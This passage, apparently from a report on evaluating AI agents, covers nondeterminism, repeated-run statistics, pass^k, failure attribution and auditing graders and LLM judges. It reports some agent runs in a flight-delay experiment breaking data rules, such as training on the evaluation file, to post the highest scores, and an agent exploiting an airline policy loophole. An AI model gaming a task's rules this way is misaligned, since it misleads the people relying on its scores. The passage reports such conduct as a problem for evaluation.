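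Yu and colleagues tested six arrangements of agents, including debate and voting, with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured sensitivity averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct model that went from the inserted error to the final answer without accounting for the agents in between. The method was much better at ranking than at predicting sizes. Its average error in predicting sizes was 0.22–0.24, against 0.25–0.26 for the direct model. It also predicts how much the text will change, not how likely the task is to fail. The matrices come from runs of a particular arrangement, so a team that rearranges its agents has to measure again. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent.

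The experiments also partly show when a group of agents is more reliable than its members. An error inserted at a single agent lowered final-answer accuracy by about 2–4 percentage points on average, while the same error in material that all the agents shared lowered it by 16–27 points. Several agents can outvote or correct one that is misinformed, but not if they have all read the same false statement. A mistake in a shared prompt is therefore a much greater risk than a mistake in one agent's instructions.

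### Finding the step that caused a failure

When the refund agent pays the wrong person, somebody has to work out which step to fix. Researchers call this failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a dataset for it, Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that the later steps adjusted to it. If there are several, the earliest counts:

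t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

Here τ is the run, and Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

Annotating failures by hand is slow and uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They had to visit websites themselves to judge whether an agent had missed a fact there. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

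Language models did poorly at matching the experts' labels. Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On logs from a more elaborate, hand-built system, they named the right step in at most 8.77% of cases.

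Results have improved since, mainly through better search methods. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how steps depend on one another, found the exact step in 46.0% of the automatically generated systems' failures and 29.1% of the hand-built system's. Its wrong answers were usually close to the right step, which may be good enough for an engineer who intends to read that part of the transcript anyway. Its tests also showed that a larger model alone is not a reliable solution. *ReCast* (2026) gave newer models the older step-by-step prompt, and GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step in only 16–32% of cases, depending on the dataset.

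Identifying the step that caused a failure is difficult partly because there may be more than one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound, so its method looks for a set of steps. Another approach is to insert an error deliberately, so that the answer is known. Who&When Pro, a successor dataset described in *CatchBench* (2026), contains 12,326 runs made this way. Even some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026).

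More fundamentally, Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a decisive error is defined by what would have happened if the step had been right, but the annotators of Who&When only read the logs. Reading a transcript can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. The same objection applies to an estimate by Sinha and colleagues, who read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. They concede that judging which steps are correct is subjective.

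Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that to establish what caused a failure, a team has to restore the agent and its environment to the moment before the suspected step, change only that step or the history behind it, and let the agent continue. For the refund agent, that would mean restoring the conversation and the database as they were after step 1, substituting the right customer, and running the rest several times. This takes some knowledge of experimental design as well as debugging, and it is rare even in research. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

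Restoring a state can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then compared restored copies with the original runs. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. This happened even though the saved data were identical and the copies agreed with one another. The saved data had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once they saved that as well, all 24 matched. Comparing only the final grades would have missed the fault, because they were the same throughout.

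## Repeated-run experiments: the same agent, different results

Pakhomov and Nijkamp could make their restored copies match the originals because they controlled the whole test environment. Most teams don't have that control. Their refund agent may pass a test on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with the same prompt and the same scripted customer, even if the team changed nothing. To measure this variation, researchers run an unchanged agent on the same tasks many times.

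### Why temperature 0 does not make a model repeat itself

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the server always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

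Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

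The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the refund agent's reply can depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the model's calculations give identical results when the server repeats them on exactly the same set of requests. This ruled out what had been a common explanation, that the parallel cores of a graphics processor finish, and therefore add, in an unpredictable order. *Understanding and Mitigating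 Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also identifies the number and version of the processors as causes.

Engineers can fix this by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the fix for SGLang, a program for serving models. However, only whoever runs the server can apply it, and most teams rent their models. The fix also wouldn't make an agent reliable. A deterministic agent repeats the same run for the same prompt, whether that run was good or bad, and a customer who words the complaint differently creates a new prompt, which could produce a different result.

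### Machines, tools and hosts

An agent's results also depend on the machine its tools run on. Anthropic engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power for *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). They kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Under the strictest limit, the system killed any run that even briefly exceeded the task's recommended resources, and 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% of runs failed this way, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

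Only part of that gain came from preventing crashes. As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many Python packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs less memory. In a similar test on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

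Repeating the runs does not remove differences caused by the machines. Averaging evens out luck, but a small machine affects every run, so the averages can be compared only if the runs used matching machines. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the machines match. It has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because of traffic, but has not measured the effect.

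These environments need continuing maintenance. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and pass rates rose most on tasks that had been failing because of drift, mismatched resources or faulty specifications. For version 4.0, it recalibrated its limits using Anthropic's method and adopted a numbering rule. The first digit changes when everyone must rerun their trials, as after any change to the agent's environment, and the second changes when regrading the old trials is enough. This maintenance needs a permanent owner, though that could be an infrastructure engineer.

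A hosted model can change in ways the team can't see. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model they tested, but they point out that the provider can change the build, load and routing behind a name at any time. In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) scored the model GLM-5.1 at 67.3 out of 100 on their own server and 60.6 through OpenRouter, a service that hosts many models. Five runs on their own server had a standard deviation of 0.94, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the OpenRouter score seems to rest on one run. The OpenRouter version passed more of the objective checks (80.6% against 72.5%) but scored lower with the LLM judges.

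Kimi K2.6 came last in the same table, with 28.1. The transcripts showed that the main cause was a fault in how OpenRouter parsed the model's tool requests. A team that read only the table would have rejected the model because of its host's error.

### Sixty thousand attempts at the same 500 tasks

The largest measurement of run-to-run variation is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in software projects, where automated tests check each of the agent's fixes. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 trials.

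The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A team that ran the agent once could have got any of the ten scores. This gap tends to widen as runs are added, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any pair of model and harness, and raised it for most. DeepSWE-preview also scored much lower, dropping from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. A team that tests at temperature 0 to get consistent results may therefore see as much variation or more, and may be testing a weaker agent than the one it plans to release.

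Runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at the normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, in transcripts thousands of tokens long. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens before one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

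The example shows how a small difference could change a result, but not how often this happens, because runs that end the same way also diverge early. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, 2026) suggest comparing only the properties that later steps use, which for a refund would be the customer, the order and the amount. A team that counts every difference in wording as instability will greatly overestimate how unstable its agent is.

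### How many runs a comparison needs

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how chance can look like an effect. Its chain of agents ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and one agent, the Diagnostician, settles the ranking. The experimenters removed agents that run only after that point, one at a time. These removals could not affect the share of the 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first. That share still moved by as much as 2.5 points, because each rerun called the Diagnostician again at a temperature of 0.3. A developer who didn't know the order of the agents could easily have attributed the change to the removed agent.

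To guard against this, a team can work out in advance how many runs it needs. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)² ≈ 16 × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs of each agent, σ the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference that the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of size Δ. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this works out as follows:

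| Difference to detect | Runs of each agent, σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points (median) | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the difference is squared in the formula, detecting one half as large takes four times as many runs. The run counts in the table also assume that the team already knows σ, which it can only learn by repeating runs.

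Each run here covers all 500 tasks, so nine runs means 4,500 trials of each agent. A shop is more likely to have 50 tasks. If they are about as variable and succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of its score will be √10 times as large, or about 4.7 points. It would then need about 90 runs to detect a 2-point difference, which is again 4,500 trials, so using fewer tasks doesn't reduce the total number of trials needed. Even 4,500 trials would only establish which agent is better on those 50 tasks, and the result might not hold for the complaints that customers send next month.

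Medical and agricultural researchers have planned experiments this way for decades, but many people who build agents don't. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a single run per task as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an engineer who built an evaluation tool admits that it reported scores to three decimal places from an experiment with no repeated runs.

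### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time, which an average score does not show. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to treat every customer correctly.

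A team could estimate pass^5 by running each task five times and counting the tasks that passed every time. If it has more runs, it can use them all. Suppose it runs a task m times and c of the trials succeed. Then, writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The first formula, pass@k, gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that have at least one success. The second, pass^k, gives the share that have only successes. Ten trials can form 120 different groups of three. If the refund agent succeeds in seven of the ten trials, only one group has no successes, so pass@3 is 99%. Only successes appear in 35 groups, so pass^3 is 29%. The team then averages each measure over its tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, or pass@1.

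For DeepSWE-preview in its better harness, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The last two figures require repeated runs because they can't be calculated from the average. Calculated that way, pass^5 would be 0.344⁵, or only about 0.5%, a thirtieth of the measured value, and pass@5 would be 88%. The calculation fails, as p^n did on a mix of easy and hard tasks, because DeepSWE-preview solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

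The 0.5% estimates how often the agent would succeed on all five of five randomly picked tasks, while pass^5 measures how often it succeeds on all five attempts at the same task. A shop can multiply the averages to estimate whether five customers with unrelated problems will all be satisfied, but it needs pass^5 to know whether five customers with the same broken kettle will get the same treatment.

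The gap between the two measures is the share of tasks that would both pass and fail at least once in five trials. It was 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview (52.9% minus 15.5%) and 27.1% for Devstral-2, a stronger model.

Podivilov and colleagues counted such tasks directly. AgentLens has 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which makes 32 tasks. They ran GLM-5.1 on all of them five times and recorded how often it passed the objective checks:

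| Passes in five trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The average pass rate was 72.5%. Fifteen of the 32 tasks passed all five runs, for a pass^5 of 47%, whereas the shortcut of raising the average pass rate to the fifth power would have given 20%. Sixteen tasks were flaky, which is too many to fit Podivilov and colleagues' description of the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable tasks.

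Yet the overall quality score, which averages these checks with five scores from LLM judges, had a standard deviation of less than one point, because tasks that happened to go well largely offset tasks that happened to go badly. A stable overall score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will treat a given customer the same way each time.

### One task, 52 times

A team that runs an agent on its own work often has one task rather than 500, and the result is graded by degree, not as right or wrong. To study this case, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether an American airline flight will leave late. They scored each finished program on a million flights that no agent could see. The score is the probability that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

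The main experiment paired three agents with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The highest and lowest average scores among the pairings were 0.0095 apart. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across its own runs, so repeated runs of the same pairing varied by more than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

Three runs of each agent were too few to rank the agents reliably. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered every way of drawing three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model. The pairing with the lower true average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the draws, depending on the pairings, compared with 50% for a coin toss. By the formula above, telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

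The highest scores were also misleading because some runs broke the task's rules about data. Ten of the 312 runs did so, including the seven with the highest scores. Five trained the program on a labelled file meant only for evaluation, and the other five calculated features from the batch of flights that the program was supposed to score. Excluding these ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread of the pairings' averages, so the cheating was not visible in the averages. A team that kept only its top result would very probably have chosen a program that broke the rules.

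Cost varied too. In a smaller experiment with the same task, three identical runs of one agent would have cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices. For a typical pairing, the most expensive of three runs cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. A budget based on one trial could be off by that much.

These effect sizes come from a single prediction task on one year's flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, two thirds of the agents' improvement disappeared, and the differences between pairings shrank even more. Results still varied more between runs than between pairings.

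### Closed models and other kinds of work

Both of these large experiments used open-weight models to write code. Most companies rent closed models, and a support agent's tasks are usually shorter and more structured than a software repair, so its results might vary less. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* provides some evidence on this. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The tasks were 26 airline cases from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and working with files.

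They define twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of its errors. The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If p is the share of successful trials at a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes four times out of five scores 0.36. By this formula, the GLM-5.1 results in AgentLens would score 0.59.

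Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models they tested. Over two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. So the problem also occurs outside programming and in closed-weight models.

However, an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, which may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models can solve a task in more ways. The score also depends on accuracy, since an agent that succeeds in 95% of trials can't score below 0.81. With only five runs, a task that the agent passes half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, so scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable. An earlier version of the paper misstated the calculation,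 and the researchers thank four outside readers for spotting the mistake.

Most models coped well when the experimenters made tools fail at random or changed the format of the tools' replies. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning did more harm, although the effect varied a lot between models and was slightly smaller in the newest ones. A team that tests only "Cancel my subscription" won't know whether "end my plan" produces the same result, as it should.

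The results in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, are more reassuring. Three complete repeats produced a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. The experimenters also had the LLM judge grade the same transcripts three times, and its verdicts alone varied by 0.95 and 0.79 points. They call both sources of noise small and report that neither changed the ranking. But the ranking included only two models, and the published figures put both at about 41.5% in the first grading. The judge also varied nearly as much as the agent, so a team that repeats only the agent's runs may attribute the judge's variation to the agent.

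None of these experiments repeats an agent's work on live customer requests. Benchmarks restore the same starting state before every run, so they leave out the changes in orders, stock levels and policies that happen between attempts in a real shop. Repeated runs also do not show whether the grader is right, because a faulty rule can fail a good refund every time.

### When a few runs are enough

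Large differences show up in a few runs. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the SWE-bench tasks in one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses and 34.9% in the other. The worst run in the better harness beat the best run in the worse one by almost 25 points, so one run of each would have shown which harness was better. Similarly, every program that followed the rules in the main flight-delay experiment scored higher than the original, although the smallest gain was only 0.0007. A team may need only a few runs to find out whether an agent helps at all, but it needs dozens to choose between two good agents.

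Rankings can also change from run to run. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents speed up existing programs, ran eight agents three times on every task. The agents in first, second and last place were the same in all three rounds. Those in third and fourth, which averaged 26.2% and 25.6%, swapped places, and those in fifth through seventh also changed order. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't establish which of two agents is better. It adds that the rule for handling repeated attempts can change which agent a reader would pick.

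Variation can be useful if a team can keep the best of several attempts. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the runs that broke the rules, then kept the program with the best evaluation score. Choosing from three attempts, which cost roughly $2, raised the median result by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to a larger model that cost about fifteen times as much per run. Ten attempts raised it by 0.0136. Going from one attempt to ten improved the weakest results about three times as much as the strongest, so most of the benefit was protection against bad luck. On the following year's flights, though, the gain from three attempts was only 0.0022.

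Repeated attempts also help with office work. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents complete long tasks in business software, such as approving an expense claim in one program and paying it in another. For the four models they tested this way, taking the best of three attempts raised the score by roughly 8 points. They call this pass@3, but it averages the best scores instead of counting the tasks solved at least once. Even the best models fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. If the scores on a task follow a bell curve, a gain of 8 points implies a standard deviation of about 9 points between attempts at the same task. That fits *Accelerate Bench*, where repeated attempts at a task differed by 7 to 13 points on average.

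A team can keep the best of several attempts only if it can reliably recognise the best one and safely discard the rest. The flight-delay experiment met both conditions, because the evaluation score ranked programs in almost exactly the same order as their results on the hidden flights, and a rejected program did no harm. A refund agent could work the same way if it drafts replies for a support manager, but not if it pays customers directly, because each attempt would move real money.

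## Audits of graders: when the score is wrong

Repeated runs can't expose a faulty grader, because it makes the same mistake every time. Someone has to compare its scores with another judgement of the same trials, usually from a person who reads the transcripts.

### Code, models and people

Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. For the refund agent, the three differ roughly as follows:

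| Grader | What it can check | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the database holds one $45 refund on the right order, whether the agent checked the customer's identity, how many turns it took | Valid results that its author did not foresee, such as store credit; whether the explanation made sense | Almost nothing per trial, once someone has written it |
| LLM judge | Whether the agent was polite, explained the decision clearly and relied on the policy it had retrieved | Anything outside the transcript, such as a refund that never reached the database; it may also grade the same transcript differently the second time | At least one model call per trial, plus human labels to check it against |
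| Person, such as a support manager | Whether the agent applied the policy sensibly in an unusual case | Details in long transcripts, especially when tired; two managers may disagree | The slowest and most expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with a model where the task needs more flexibility, and with people sparingly, mainly to check the code and model graders. At five minutes a transcript, a support manager would need more than 40 hours to grade 500 trials, and would have to start again after the next change to the prompt.

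### What should count as a pass

The customer cares about the money, so the refund agent's graders should start with the outcome. But the outcome can be misleading. In *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, Arize, which sells evaluation software, notes that an agent may pass after issuing risky commands or retrying until it happens to get the answer. An agent may also fail despite choosing the right plan and tools, because an outside service timed out. Arize therefore recommends recording timeouts, expired credentials and stale data separately from the agent's bad decisions. Otherwise, if the payment service were down all afternoon, every trial would be marked "fail" and an engineer would try to fix a prompt with nothing wrong with it.

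A reasonable compromise is for the shop to grade the outcome of every trial, and to grade the path only for faults it would object to even if the outcome were good, such as a skipped identity check.

For tasks with several parts, Anthropic also recommends partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but can't complete the refund is better than one that fails immediately, but both fail under pass-or-fail scoring. A team can require a minimum weighted total across graders, require every grader to pass, or combine the two.

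A minimum total on its own would be dangerous. If each of the refund agent's five steps earns 20% and the pass mark is 75%, an agent that never checks who the customer is passes with 80%. So does an agent that skips the payment but still confirms the refund. The shop can prevent both by making the identity check and the payment compulsory and weighting only the other steps.

Averages of partial scores are also ambiguous. An agent that completes four fifths of its trials and fails immediately in the rest averages 80%, but so does the agent that never pays anybody. Partial credit helps show where trials go wrong, but the shop also needs to know how many trials were completely right.

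### Good work marked as failure

In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that no agent could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

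The 53-point gain can't all be attributed to the grader, because the new scaffold changed the agent as well as the test, and Anthropic doesn't report how much each contributed. The rounding fault is clear, though, since 96.12 is the right answer to two decimal places. A tolerance would fix it, but someone has to choose the tolerance for each task, because a refund of $44.99 on a $45 kettle is only a cent off and is probably still a bug.

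In Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, an agent could be asked to write a script without being told where to save it, then fail because the tests checked only one location. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts the task as at fault if the tests require something that isn't in the prompt, even if the agent also made mistakes. The agent is at fault if it ignored a clear instruction, ran out of time because its strategy was inefficient, or failed to use a standard technique that the prompt could reasonably leave out. What a prompt can reasonably leave out is debatable. The shop's prompt needn't explain that refunds are in dollars, for example, but it should specify whether store credit counts as a refund.

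A fault that lowers every agent's score equally may leave the ranking intact, but METR's time-horizon tasks had a fault that favoured some models over others. Several tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, while the grader required it to exceed that score. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, and models that ignored the stated goal did better. A team using those results to choose an agent would have partly favoured models that didn't follow instructions.

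A case from τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is harder to judge. While handling a flight booking, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline, however, might not want an agent that searches its policy for loopholes on customers' behalf. Reading the transcript can't settle whether the score is wrong, because that depends on what the airline wants. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide whether to change the policy or the test.

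Anthropic suggests suspecting the task when a strong model fails it in all of 100 trials. An agent with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 trials, and when current models never succeed, the cause is usually a broken task. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution for every task. This shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct answer, although they may still reject others.

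### Failures marked as success

People probably look harder for grader faults when a score disappoints them than when it pleases them. If so, the faults they find will mostly be ones that lowered scores, and inflated scores will go uncorrected.

Arize recounts an example from a talk that Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, gave at its conference. In a test of agents that analyse data, a newer model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points. Buleandra was about to report this to Anthropic's researchers as a real gain in capability, but checked the result first. The transcripts showed that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This is often sensible, but in this test it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

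More runs would not have exposed the problem, because the habit repeatedly helped the newer model. The grader may even have been correct about every answer. This is a single anecdote, and Arize sells tools for inspecting transcripts, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a repeatable difference between two models can still be attributed to the wrong cause.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked more systematically for faults in ten agent benchmarks. They found that SWE-bench Verified has too few tests, so an incorrect fix can pass, and that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes. They report that such faults can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true success rate of 20% could appear as 40%. Applying their checklist for benchmark builders to CVE-Bench,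 a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

The empty responses pass because τ-bench grades the final database. When the agent should refuse a request, the expected final database is the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing passes.

Removing the refusal tasks would create the opposite fault. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested web search in Claude, and had to include questions Claude should answer from memory as well as ones it should look up. Otherwise it might have ended up with a model that searched for almost everything. If all the shop's tasks are valid claims, an agent that pays everybody gets full marks. If half are invalid, that agent scores 50%, but so does an agent that ignores every message. The shop can run both dummy agents before it tests a real one, and it can catch the one that ignores messages by requiring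 a message that explains the refusal.

Audits published in 2026 have tried to make the search for faults more orderly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts them by where they occur:

| Location | Kinds of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Wrong logic, wrong handling of data, wrong format | The shop's expected refund leaves out the sales tax |
| Evaluation script | Biased judges, mismatches with the instructions, incomplete coverage, wrong tolerances, randomness that the script doesn't allow for | CORE-Bench's rejection of 96.12 |
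| Instructions | Missing requirements, contradictions, impossible tasks | The unstated file path in Terminal-Bench |
| Environment | Missing software, wrong paths, too few resources | Runs that crash for lack of memory |

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. It labels each run as a real agent failure, a success the grader missed, a broken task, or a case where the saved evidence was insufficient to tell. Because the sample includes only runs with failing scores, the audit can estimate how many of them were really successes, but not how many passing runs should have failed. A team that checks its own grader should also read some of the runs that passed.

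### Checking a judge against people

An LLM judge needs the same scrutiny, and for a judge a team can put numbers on the errors. The support manager reads a sample of transcripts and marks each as a pass or a fail, without seeing the judge's verdict. The team puts some of these labels aside as a held-out set. It uses the rest to improve the judge's rubric, rewriting it wherever the judge and the manager disagree for a bad reason. When the rubric is finished, the team runs the judge on the held-out set and calculates two figures:

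- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of good trials that the judge passes
- the true negative rate (TNR), the share of bad trials that the judge fails

The held-out set has to be separate because a rubric tuned to particular transcripts will do better on those than on new ones. A team that keeps revising the rubric after looking at the held-out results needs fresh labels.

Overall agreement with the manager is a poor substitute for these two rates. If 80% of the refund agent's trials are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the manager 80% of the time and never catches a mistake. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 catches 80% of the bad trials, but its agreement is only slightly higher, at 88%.

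Once the team knows both rates, it can correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 trials, of which 800 are truly good. The judge passes 720 of the good trials and 40 of the 200 bad ones, so it reports a pass rate of 76%. Writing θ for the true rate:

observed rate = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

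With the shop's figures, this is (0.76 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.56 / 0.7, which is 80%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the two rates add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad trials equally often, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

The correction fixes the total but not the individual verdicts. Of the 240 trials the judge marked as failures, 80 were good, so an engineer who reads the failures to find bugs will waste a third of the effort.

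The two rates are also only estimates. If the shop measured them on 100 labelled trials, 80 good and 20 bad, the 95% interval around the corrected figure runs from about 70% to 90%. If those 100 trials were a random sample of the thousand, the manager's labels alone would give an interval of about 72% to 88%. For a single estimate, then, this correction adds nothing to the labels the shop already has.

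The judge becomes worthwhile when the shop uses it on many later runs, especially to compare two versions of the agent. An error in the measured rates affects both versions similarly. With these rates, a fall of 7 points in the judge's pass rate means a true fall of 10 points, since 7 / 0.7 = 10. But this assumes the judge is equally accurate on both versions. A new model might write more convincing closing messages when it has failed, and the judge would then miss more failures.

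Arize advises teams to measure an LLM judge again whenever its model or the mix of tasks changes, and to keep its prompt, model, rubric and output format under one version number. Otherwise the agent can appear to improve when only the judge has changed. Arize also recommends having the judge cite the passage that supports its verdict so that a person can check it quickly. Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each quality, such as empathy or clarity, instead of one for everything.

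All of this assumes the manager's labels are correct, but they may not be stable. Shankar and colleagues observed in 2024 that people's criteria shift as they grade. A manager who passes curt replies at first may be failing them by the fiftieth transcript, so the early labels then need rechecking. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. When they don't, the shop may never have decided what it wants, and a better judge won't fix that.

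This is mixed evidence for a new kind of job. A data scientist and a support manager can do the work together, but someone has to repeat it whenever the judge model or the policy changes, which is a good reason to give the judge a permanent owner.

### Agents that exploit the test

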